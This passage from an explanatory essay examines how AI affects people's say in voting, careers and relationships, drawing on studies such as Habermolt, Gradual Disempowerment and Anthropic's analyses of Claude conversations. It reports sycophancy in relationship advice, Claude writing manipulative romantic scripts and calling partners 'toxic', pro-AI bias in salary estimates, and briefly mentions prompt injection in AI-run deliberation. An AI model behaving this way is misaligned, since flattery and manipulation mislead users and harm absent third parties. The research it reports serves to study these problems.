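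The researchers compared the models with a simple rule that left-wing participants always choose Lula's proposals and right-wing ones always choose Bolsonaro's. The models did better in 21 of 24 comparisons. They also predicted choices between two proposals from the same candidate, where the rule does not apply, with 65% to 77% accuracy.

In this test, the models predicted people's preferences only from details such as age, sex, education, location and political leaning, without seeing any of their choices. The 76.7% figure therefore shows how well a model can guess what people like Ruth want. An agent that knew Ruth's own past choices would probably do better. At the tested accuracy, an agent that voted on 40 measures would go against her wishes about nine times.

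All six models predicted the choices of left-leaning and university-educated participants more accurately than those of other participants. Some also changed their answers when the researchers reordered the options. Gudiño-Rosero concludes that language models are not ready for a full system of this kind, though the models tested are now several generations old.

Accuracy also depends on the ballot. In *Generative AI voting* (2024), Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras had language models imitate voters in real elections. In US elections with two options, the models matched people's actual choices 84.5% of the time. In a vote on local projects in the Swiss city of Aarau, which had many options, the match was only about 6%. An agent that can tell which of two presidential candidates Ruth prefers may be a poor guide to how she would divide a city budget.

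### What happened on Habermolt

Habermolt is a public website on which AI agents take part in political discussions for their users. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes how each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks for discussions it has enough information to join. It writes an opinion for the user, may propose a joint statement, and ranks the statements that agents have proposed. A voting rule then picks the winning statement. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email points out something that may misrepresent them.

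The site had gathered 2,404 opinions from 159 agents in 140 discussions when the researchers analysed it. The average similarity between opinions, where 1 is the maximum, was 0.745 when agents wrote from their notes alone and 0.649 when they first interviewed the user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same four words. Agents with longer notes didn't write more distinctive opinions. Opinions from agents that people ran outside the site, probably on a wider range of models, were just as similar to one another.

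Only 33 of the opinions came after an interview on the topic, so the comparison is tentative. But where the models lacked information about their users, they seem to have filled the gaps with their own biases. If so, giving every citizen a separate agent would not make their votes independent, because agents built on similar models could all make the same mistake, just as voters who follow one adviser could.

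Of the 91 people whose agents on the site had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied with their agents' opinions, or they may not have checked them. Lavi relies on citizens to step in when something matters to them, but the Habermolt figures suggest that few would.

### If the agent predicted perfectly

If these problems were solved and Ruth's agent always voted exactly as she would have, she would keep her influence over the count and save a lot of time. But voting usually involves more than recording a preference.

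Ruth might have changed her mind while deciding, perhaps after arguing with her sister, so it isn't obvious which of her views a perfect prediction should match. A prediction of the view she holds today leaves out any such change. But if the agent predicts the view she would reach after a month of reading and arguing, it may vote against the levy while she still supports it, and she couldn't check whether it was right. Low and colleagues point out that deliberation is supposed to change people's preferences as well as add them up. On Habermolt, most of the deliberation happens while the user is away, and the researchers don't know whether it changes users' own views.

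Ruth would also find it harder to answer for her vote. If the council cuts the evening bus and a neighbour asks why she supported that, she can only say that her agent predicted she would. The ballot is secret, so she never owed anyone an explanation, but people who cast their own votes can ask themselves whether they were wrong. It would help if Ruth could read the agent's reasons afterwards and decide whether she accepts them, but the decision would already have taken effect, and there might be hundreds to review each year.

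The biggest loss may be the ability to persuade other people, which gives ordinary people much of their political influence. For example, a bus driver might go door to door to save the evening service. If the residents' agents vote from stored profiles, the driver has to change residents' minds and hope their profiles get updated. If the agents respond to arguments directly, the driver has to persuade software, as does everyone else, including people who know how to exploit it. Gudiño-Rosero's thesis also studies how AI-run deliberation could be distorted by "prompt injection", which means hiding instructions to an AI in ordinary text.

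Losing voters also need a reason to accept the result. They can ask for a recount of paper ballots, but they can't easily check a million predictions about what other people would have wanted. Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that fair and transparent procedures are necessary where people's interests and values conflict, and that some parts of democracy are valuable in themselves and should not be automated. They would keep language models well away from formal decisions but use them in public debate, where people look for information, organise and hold leaders to account.

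### People who do not vote now

Much of this loss applies only to people who already take part in politics. Someone who works nights and never votes isn't weighing the levy, defending a vote or trying to persuade anyone. An agent would give that person some influence over the result, where now they have almost none.

Suppose a town has 1,000 adults and only 400 vote on the levy, which loses by 220 to 180. Among the 600 who stayed at home, 360 support it and 240 oppose it. If everyone had voted, it would have passed by 540 to 460. If each of the 600 had an agent that predicted their choice correctly 77% of the time and voted accordingly, the levy would also have passed, by about 512 to 488.

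But a slight bias could reverse that small margin. If the agents predicted only 70% of the levy's supporters correctly, but still 77% of its opponents, the levy would lose by about 513 to 487. The uneven accuracy in the Brazilian test is therefore a serious problem, especially if the people who are hardest to predict are also the least likely to vote.

Majumdar and colleagues found more encouraging results in simulations based on the Aarau vote. They removed voters whose low digital skills, weak interest in politics or distrust of institutions made them resemble likely abstainers, and replaced them with AI agents. This did more to restore the original result than replacing randomly chosen voters, especially under voting rules designed to represent different groups fairly. However, these voters had all taken part in the real vote, which let the researchers check the outcome. Real abstainers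 may differ, and those who abstain because they distrust the system may not want an AI to represent them in it.

People who already vote could use the agents too. In *Ten Ways AI Will Change Democracy*, the security expert Bruce Schneier predicted in 2023 that AI proxies would greatly increase participation but make people even less engaged in understanding politics. In the example, the 600 who stayed at home would gain influence. But if the 400 regular voters also handed their votes to agents, the town could have full turnout with hardly anyone thinking about the levy.

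## AI as career adviser, recruiter and competitor for work

Ruth can vote without anyone's permission, but to get a job she needs somebody to offer her one. AI can advise her on what work to look for, interview her for an employer, negotiate her pay, or do the work itself so that nobody needs to hire her. She can ignore bad advice and apply elsewhere after a rejection, but she can do very little if AI fills prescriptions more cheaply than any pharmacist.

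### Advice that leans towards AI careers

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), of Bar-Ilan University in Israel, tested whether language models favour AI itself. For the first version of *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, they put 100 questions to 17 models. Each question asked for a top five, such as the best fields to study, without mentioning AI. Four of the models were proprietary, including versions of GPT and Claude, and the other 13 were open-weight models, which anyone can download.

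| Topic | Proprietary models: lists with AI | Average rank of AI when listed | Open-weight models: lists with AI | Average rank of AI when listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fields to study | 99% | 1.0 | 96% | 1.5 |
| Start-up sectors | 100% | 1.0 | 93% | 1.5 |
| Industries to work in | 84% | 1.3 | 60% | 2.1 |
| Investments | 70% | 1.5 | 52% | 2.1 |

These lists don't prove that the models are biased. AI was growing fast, and the questions were about what was best or most promising at the time, so an impartial adviser might often have named AI too. The researchers acknowledge that there is no correct list to compare the answers with.

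Their salary test is better evidence because they could check the models' answers against official wage records. They asked models to estimate pay for jobs with AI-related titles and for other jobs in the same occupation, industry and place. The proprietary models overestimated pay for the AI jobs by about 10 percentage points more than for the others, and the open-weight models by about 4 points more.

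The lean persisted in newer models. In a later version of the paper, Trabelsi and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and found an average gap of 7.5 points. At that rate, an otherwise accurate model would give estimates $6,000 apart for two jobs that both paid $80,000. When the researchers changed only the job title, an AI title raised the estimated salary by 10%, about 7% more than the real difference in pay justified.

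The study didn't test whether anyone chose a career because of such answers. Most people in Luettgau and colleagues' British trial said they had followed a chatbot's personal advice, but that trial didn't measure career changes either.

### How a small lean can fill or empty a profession

Suppose 500,000 students choose a field each year, and 25,000 of them choose AI. Half of all students ask a chatbot for advice, and its tendency to favor AI leads 2% of those who ask to choose AI instead of another field. That sends 5,000 more students into AI, an increase of 20%. The effect would be hard to spot in any one conversation, because the other 98% of those who ask choose what they would have chosen anyway. If most of the 5,000 would otherwise have studied pharmacy, hospitals could run short of pharmacists a few years later.

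Human careers advisers have leanings too, but these differ. If 1,000 advisers each spoke to 250 of these students, and each was equally likely to push 2% of them towards AI or away from it, their effects would mostly cancel out, as independent voters' mistakes do. The net shift would typically be about 160 students, compared with 5,000 if every adviser pushed the same way.

Career advice can also become wrong because too many people follow it. If a chatbot tells 100,000 students that careers in AI pay best, and they follow that advice, they will compete for the same jobs when they graduate. The advice may be right for the first few thousand who act on it and wrong for the rest. This is less of a problem for a personal decision such as whether to take a particular job in another city, because the right answer hardly depends on how many other people ask.

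### When an AI conducts the interview

The largest field experiment on AI job interviews took place in the Philippines, at a recruitment firm hiring entry-level customer service staff for large companies. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The agent disclosed at the start that it was an AI. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview and a standardised test before deciding whether to make an offer. The main results compare 53,660 applications assigned directly to the AI or to a human, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment.

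The firm made offers to 9.7% of applicants interviewed by the AI, compared with 8.7% of those interviewed by a person. Applicants interviewed by the AI were also 17% more likely to get a job and still be in it a month later. The firm's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

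The AI seems to have helped because it interviewed more consistently and drew out more information relevant to the job. Of the applicants given a choice, 78% picked the AI, and those with lower test scores were more likely to pick it. About 3% of applicants interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, half the rate among those interviewed by people. But 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected 7% of interviews.

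Applicants who get a fuller hearing have more influence over the result, so in this case AI may have given them more control over their careers. But the finding applies to an AI that gathers information for a human who decides. It also comes from a single firm, which supplied the data, and Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended. Recruiters made an offer to anyone they judged good enough, so one applicant could succeed without taking a job from another. Where the number of vacancies is fixed, better interviews could change who gets hired without increasing how many people are hired.

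In other systems the AI also grades the applicant. *Better Together* (2025) describes field experiments in which candidates could pass or fail an AI interview. In one, the AI rated about 21% of those who completed the interview as having no knowledge of a required programming skill they had listed on their CVs. Such a check helps honest applicants who lose out to people with inflated CVs, but an applicant whom the AI misjudges may never get to explain herself to a person.

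### Rejected by every employer at once

One wrong rejection matters less if the next employer judges differently. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when many employers use hiring algorithms from the same supplier, using records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants had played online games meant to measure traits such as attention and willingness to take risks, and algorithms from the company pymetrics used the results to decide whether to recommend them. Applicants without a recommendation were unlikely to reach a human reviewer.

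Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them, more than chance would predict. The researchers then ran the algorithms on a sample of applicants as if each had applied much more widely. No one was rejected by every algorithm. But applicants needed to try 25 positions to reduce their risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. In an earlier experiment with 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, rejections were roughly independent of one another.

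These were older algorithms from one supplier. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' ratings of CVs tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had made them. In a simulation, 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the roughly 0.3% (0.75 to the power of 20) expected if the firms had judged independently.

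Some of those applicants presumably deserved to be rejected everywhere, as someone without a pharmacy qualification would if she applied for pharmacist jobs. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, show how hard it is to separate good judgement from shared prejudice. They had ten models choose between pairs of fictitious applicants, before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave as intended. Post-training made the models better at choosing applicants whose skills fitted the job. It also made them 3.6% less likely to pick older applicants, and raised the share of candidates rejected by all ten models from 5.6% to 17.3%. The models were small enough to run on a single chip, so those that large employers use may behave differently.

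Kim and colleagues also describe a counterargument. Employers still have the same number of jobs to fill, so a shared judge doesn't necessarily leave more people unemployed. The applicants it favours get several offers and can choose the job they like best, and applicants may be better off on average. But this does little for the people at the bottom of every list. Ruth can normally improve her chances by applying to more hospitals, but if they all rely on the same judgement, doing so helps her very little. Auditing one employer at a time, as some laws require, wouldn't reveal the problem.

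### When an agent negotiates for the worker

Workers can use AI too. In Anthropic's Project Deal, the office market in which AI agents traded for employees without consulting them, the 69 agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. These agents all ran on the stronger model, Opus. The comparison with the weaker model, Haiku, came from parallel markets whose deals nobody carried out.

Anthropic estimates that an Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent would have, and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was only $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people represented by Opus in one mixed market and by Haiku in another, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku.

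The instructions people gave their agents seemed to matter less than which model they had. Some people asked for hard bargaining and others for friendliness, but once Anthropic accounted for the hard bargainers' higher asking prices, these instructions had no clear effect on sales or prices. If this held more widely, a worker's pay could depend more on which agent she could afford than on how she wanted to bargain.

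That is an inference, because the experiment involved trades among colleagues for goods such as snowboards and ping-pong balls. Salaries involve larger sums, more information and often a fixed pay scale. Ruth could also compare her salary with other pharmacists' pay, whereas the employees had no market price for a used bicycle in their office. But a hospital chain that hires hundreds of people a year has more reason than she does to pay for the best negotiator, and she would see only the chain's offer.

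### The argument that institutions need people's work

All this assumes that employers still want to hire people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what would happen if they didn't. It is the academic source for the idea that people could lose control of society without any AI seizing power, and it makes six main claims.

The paper's first claim is that economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees this. It acknowledges that many governments have treated people terribly, but points out that even brutal regimes have needed people to run them and have tended to collapse when they failed to meet basic needs.

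The second claim is that institutions serve people partly because people deliberately pressure them, for example by voting, striking or boycotting, and partly because institutions need people. Wages have made up about 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers who will follow orders. A hospital that can't open its pharmacy without Ruth has to pay her and listen to her complaints, even if its managers care nothing about her.

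Kulveit and colleagues support this with the example of "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue. These governments depend less on taxing their citizens, so they can more easily ignore them and buy the loyalty of elites. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it still needs its people's work and taxes. Its history suggests that established institutions can resist the pressure to ignore citizens, but it doesn't show whether they could if the state needed nobody's labour.

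According to the third claim, people's influence weakens as AI takes over their work. Strikes lose their force if an employer can run the business without the strikers, and boycotts matter less when consumers have less money. People could still vote, but the politicians they elect might rely on AI to decide which laws to pass and how to write them.

The usual objection is that machines have replaced workers for centuries while people became better off. The reply is that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move on to others, whereas AI may be able to do the new tasks too. The paper includes a simplified forecast in which wages rise at first, then collapse before AI has automated everything. An early rise in wages would therefore not refute the argument, which makes it hard to test early on. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies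 uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If AI mastered office work but not nursing or plumbing, states would still need millions of workers.

The fourth claim is that AI will pursue existing incentives more effectively, including harmful ones. A media company that profits from addictive content could use AI to make it more addictive, but AI could also help a company that profits from serving its customers well. The fourth claim therefore depends mostly on the third, because companies would profit less from serving customers who have little money or workers they don't need.

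The fifth claim is that failures spread, because economic, political and cultural power can each be used to gain the others. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its wealth to influence laws and public attitudes. The paper uses this claim to answer the objections that governments would keep companies in check and that people would notice what was happening and stop it. The companies that gained most from replacing workers would have the money and the motive to oppose any attempt to slow them down.

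A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would support people financially but further weaken their influence, because they would rely on a state that no longer needed them. Yet most pensioners no longer work, and politicians still court them because they vote. So people can keep political influence without working, at least while elections decide who governs. It is less clear whether elections would keep that power in a state that needed no workers, taxpayers or human soldiers, and neither side has much evidence because no such state has existed.

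The last claim is that people could end up unable to command resources or influence events, and might even die out. The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while their share of economic and political power shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The first doesn't have to lead to the second. If the economy grew a hundredfold and people's share of it fell to 2%, they would still have twice as much as before. But AI systems might outbid people for land and energy, making housing and food unaffordable even if entertainment cost almost nothing. This last claim is the most speculative, but the argument would still matter without it, since most people would object to losing their say even if they stayed rich.

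### What the labour market showed in 2026

If the argument is right, employers will need fewer people. So far, any such effect is mostly confined to young people looking for their first jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no widespread job losses in US payroll records covering millions of workers up to June 2026. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed work. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and the declines were concentrated where AI was used mainly to automate tasks.

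Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, likewise finds that unemployment rose more in occupations exposed to AI because people took longer to find work, not because more of them lost their jobs. AI only partly explains slower job-finding. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, attribute about half of the overall decline in US job-finding since mid-2023 to workers in less exposed occupations.

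However, in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no unusual rise in unemployment among recent US graduates in summer 2026, even when they counted people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking. Both results can be true, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take another job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that the gap they found shrinks when they account for education, partly predates generative AI, and is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys.

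The European evidence is also mixed. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that full-time employment of Germans aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations fell 14% from late 2022, while total employment in those occupations grew slightly. But the EU agency Eurofound found no disproportionate effect on young people. It studied a wider age group, 15 to 29, and occupations where workers actually use AI rather than those where they could use it.

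None of this shows that institutions have become less responsive to people, which is the most important part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. The hiring data bear only on its first step, and experienced workers still have their jobs and bargaining power. A lasting shortage of entry-level jobs would still be a problem, because beginners need those jobs to become experienced workers. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to invest less in human skills once they anticipate automation, which would make it harder to do without AI.

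### What a benevolent AI would change

A benevolent adviser wouldn't deceive students by exaggerating salaries in AI. It would also have to consider the combined effect of its advice on everyone it advises. If 40,000 students wanted AI jobs but there was room for only 30,000, it could warn them all and let them decide, but too many or too few might then apply. Or it could steer 10,000 of them elsewhere, perhaps towards work that suited them better. Fewer people would then train for jobs that didn't exist, but the adviser would largely decide which professions filled up.

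A benevolent AI recruiter would judge applicants without prejudice and tell them honestly why it rejected them. This would remove much of what is unfair about AI hiring. But it could still misjudge an applicant, and if every hospital used it, that person would have nowhere else to apply.

Ruth might not want a benevolent AI to negotiate her salary. An AI that aimed at the good of everyone it affected might accept less so that the hospital could hire another nurse. An agent that only tried to do what she wanted would press for more money, and the hospital's agent would resist.

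Benevolence would do less to limit AI as a competitor for work than as an adviser or recruiter. A hospital has more reason to replace Ruth with an AI pharmacist if the AI is careful and kind to patients. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend is not enough, because society could drift away from what people want even if every system followed its instructions.

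An AI that cared about people could still weaken the argument in another way. If the systems running companies and governments aimed to benefit people, those institutions would have a reason to look after even people whose work they no longer needed. Ruth might then be better off than she is now, with a good income and no night shifts. But she could no longer get the hospital to change anything by threatening to leave.

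## AI in personal relationships

Ruth's partner, Daniel, presumably cares whether Ruth herself answers his messages, whereas a hospital may not care whether a person or an AI fills its prescriptions. When Ruth asks a chatbot for relationship advice, the advice also affects Daniel, who isn't part of the conversation. The chatbot has only her account of him, and he may never find out that she asked.

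### What 1.5 million conversations contained

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of them had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, which deals with whole societies, but this study examined how a conversation can affect one person. The researchers call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values.

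Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a local forest. An AI might convince her that the land is degraded scrub when it is home to endangered species. Or she might know the facts but be pressured during the conversation, without noticing, to rank economic needs above protecting the forest. Or she might know the facts and care about the forest, but be short of time and have the AI write her public comment, which then misstates her position. She could have written that comment well herself. The definition therefore concerns what happens to people, regardless of the abilities they keep, and doesn't treat deference as harmful in itself.

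Anthropic's summary of the paper applies the same tests to Ruth and Daniel, a couple having relationship problems. If Ruth asked whether Daniel was manipulating her, a chatbot might wrongly agree that he was. It might tell her to put protecting herself first, although she cares more about talking to him. Or it might draft an angry message she would never have written, and she might send it.

A transcript rarely shows what a person values or what they do next, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest.

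| What the conversation could lead to | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements that aren't the person's own | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions that don't fit the person's values | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases were rare, but at the rate found for false beliefs, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 severe cases. The moderate figures need more caution because repeatedly asking "what should I do" about significant decisions could be rated moderate for actions. Ruth's Saturday conversation might therefore have counted even if the advice was good.

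About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with roughly 5% for health and under 1% for software development. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, because people who ask about a partner often hand over a moral judgement or a choice that depends on their values, while people who ask for help with code seldom do.

### Messages that people sent and regretted

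When people delegated their actions to Claude, it most often wrote complete scripts for them, and personal relationships were the most common subject. In one group of conversations, it wrote romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. It chose emojis, told users to wait three or four hours before replying, estimated their chances and suggested manipulative tactics. Users sent the messages almost unchanged and came back for more. In other conversations, Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them.

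Some users later regretted what they had sent to partners, former partners or relatives, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These illustrative phrases come from summaries that a language model wrote to protect users' privacy, and Sharma and colleagues found during development that such summaries weren't always faithful to the conversations.

The researchers found signs that people had acted against their values in 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 270, and signs that people had adopted false beliefs in 0.048%, or about 720. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot. But the method could also overcount, because people may regret a message that represented them accurately. For example, a man whose declaration of love is rejected may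 disown it even if he meant what he said.

A transcript also can't show what a partner is really like. If Claude agrees with a woman that her husband is abusive, it may be more confident than her account justifies and still be right. The study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether these people would have done better by asking a friend.

### Why users' ratings don't expose the problem

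Users can rate Claude's answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or taken on someone else's. They stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because those users still believed them. A company that relied on ratings might therefore learn about messages people regretted, but it would miss a woman who wrongly left her husband and remained grateful for the advice.

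Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, a system that scores possible answers by how much people would like them. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 made-up prompts that invited disempowering answers. They had Claude write 32 answers to each prompt and found that the answers the preference model scored highest were about as disempowering as the answers overall. Training on its scores probably wouldn't make this problem much worse, but wouldn't solve it either.

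The share of rated conversations with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't say why. Users may have become more willing to discuss painful subjects, or different users may have started leaving ratings.

### How often Claude takes the user's side

The most common way Claude risked leaving people with false beliefs was by agreeing with what they already believed. This is sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Anthropic measured sycophancy in Claude's replies to the roughly 38,000 requests for personal guidance it collected in spring 2026. Another Claude model judged each reply on whether Claude was frank, kept praise in proportion and held its position when the user objected.

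Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships. The rate for spirituality was higher, at 38%, but far more people asked about relationships, so that topic had the most sycophantic conversations, around 1,100. For example, Claude agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or helped someone see romantic interest in ordinary friendliness.

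Anthropic partly blames pressure from users for Claude's higher rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations. People objected to Claude's answers in 21% of these conversations, compared with 15% elsewhere, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with objections and 9% of those without. But the extra objections can't explain much of the gap. If the 18% and 9% rates held for every topic, the extra objections would raise the rate for relationships by only about half a percentage point. Users' one-sided stories may matter more.

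Anthropic used these patterns to create training examples for Claude Opus 4.7, which was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. In the test, Opus 4.7 continued real conversations in which an older model had already been sycophantic. One user asked whether their texts were clingy. An older model changed its answer when the user objected, while Opus 4.7 said that the texts weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Opus 4.7 also differed from Opus 4.6 in other ways, so Anthropic can't tell how much of the improvement came from the training examples.

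The problem extends beyond Claude. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models for "social sycophancy", which means protecting a person's self-image too much. The researchers presented moral conflicts from each side in turn, and in 48% of cases the models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they weren't wrong. Ruth and Daniel could each ask the same chatbot about their quarrel and both come away feeling vindicated.

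A less agreeable chatbot would still have only Ruth's account. McMaster University's *Why people are turning to AI first for relationship advice* points out that one partner's account may leave out the couple's history, their balance of power, or what the other partner said. A trained counsellor notices gaps and asks about them. A chatbot that doesn't ask may give Ruth a coherent explanation of Daniel's behaviour that he could have corrected in a sentence. She would hear a good case for only one side, like the analysts in Anthropic's coin-toss experiment.

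### Whether sycophancy makes people less willing to apologise

Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford, became interested in sycophantic AI because students were using AI to draft breakup texts, according to Live Science's *AI for breakup texts?*. For *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), she and her co-authors first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed what the poster had done in 51% of cases on average. The models included GPT-4o and others that are now well out of date.

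The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being someone the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that took their side or one that didn't. The table compares those who got the sycophantic reply or chatbot with those who got the critical one.

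| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's warmth | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's stated source | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Repairing the relationship could mean apologising, taking the initiative to improve things or changing one's own behaviour. In letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that the reply came from a human made a clear difference to these effects, although people trusted the reply more when they thought it came from a human.

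The effects were smallest when people discussed real conflicts, which is the case closest to ordinary use. The gap in willingness to repair was about half a point on a seven-point scale. That gap is also less clearly a harm, because the forum had judged that people in the imagined conflicts were at fault, but only the participants knew what had happened in the real ones. Some of them may have owed no apology, and a person whose partner bullies her may be better off less willing to make peace. The researchers also measured intentions right after the chat and didn't track who apologised.

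Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% better and were more inclined to use the same source again. They often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "fair", even though those chatbots were less likely to mention how the other person might see things. This may be how the effect works, since someone who spends eight rounds discussing her own reasons gets little prompting to think about the other person's.

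### Whether disagreement changes anyone's mind

The experiments compared agreement with criticism and had no neutral chatbot, so the difference in results could mean that agreement hardened people's positions, that criticism softened them, or both. The researchers also found that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval.

In a Michigan study of 482 adults, disagreement from an AI had little effect on people. If the same is true of quarrels like those in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, then most of the gap came from the AI's agreement. A chatbot that stopped flattering Ruth would then do less harm, because it would no longer push her away from an apology, but it would do little to persuade her to make one she had already decided against.

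*How AI Sources Can Increase Openness to Opposing Views* seems more hopeful. In four studies with 2,061 participants, people were more receptive to messages they disagreed with when the source was an AI rather than a person. They saw the AI as less biased and less intent on persuading them. But the messages concerned potentially polarising issues, and few people feel about a public issue as they do about how they treat their partner. The studies also compared an AI with a person, so an AI's disagreement could move people more than a human stranger's would and still move them only slightly.

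### Companions and matchmakers

Some people treat an AI as a partner or friend. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe attachment in about 1 in 1,200 conversations. Where attachment was at least moderate, people mostly used Claude as a substitute for a therapist or a romantic partner, and some gave it a name and an anniversary. People don't always set out to form these attachments. The paper cites an analysis of a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, several of whom first used the AI for something practical.

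It is much less clear whether AI replaces human contact. A 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, which Cheng and colleagues cite, found that nearly a third of US teenagers had talked to an AI instead of a person about something serious. But some of them might otherwise have talked to nobody. In Anthropic's guidance study, 22% of people mentioned also turning to family, friends, professionals or other sources, and the rest may have done so without mentioning it. About a quarter of the conversations in which people depended heavily on Claude involved someone whose human support had collapsed. A transcript can't show whether the loneliness or the dependence came first.

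Randomised trials can separate the two. In one, the Google DeepMind study, some participants felt less comfortable asking other people for advice after five days. This gives some reason for concern, but it is a change in attitude and doesn't show that they saw their friends less. Jennifer Watters, who teaches third grade in New York, told Education Week (2026) that pupils who use chatbots for emotional support have become less willing to sort out problems with one another. One teacher's impression can't establish the cause, but children have had less time than adults to learn to settle quarrels.

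An AI matchmaker differs because it affects whom people meet. If Ruth left Daniel and joined a dating service that used one, everyone it introduced her to would have agreed to its involvement, and she could still turn them all down. She would have the least influence over whom it left out. She couldn't tell whether it had passed over someone she would have loved, and neither could the service, which can learn how a couple get on only if it introduces them. If most single people in her city used the same matchmaker, someone it ranked low would have few other places to look, like a job applicant whom every employer's software rejects.

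### If the advice were excellent

Suppose Ruth's chatbot had none of these faults, and it asked what Daniel would say, noticed what she had left out, and told her plainly when she was wrong. Chatbots may soon give advice this good. In *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026), teachers, counsellors and others with experience of giving advice compared answers to 50 Reddit posts without knowing who had written each answer. They ranked answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the top-voted Reddit comments, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit. The posts were about self-discipline, which usually involves only one person, and the raters judged how helpful the advice looked, not whether it helped anyone.

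Daniel hasn't agreed to a third party in the relationship, even if the chatbot's advice is perfect. The more Ruth tells the chatbot, the better its advice, so she has a reason to paste in years of his messages, including what he wrote the week his father died. But people also tell their friends about their partners, and it would be wrong to let a partner veto that. A rule requiring people to get their partner's permission before seeking advice would most benefit controlling partners, who already try to cut people off from outside help.

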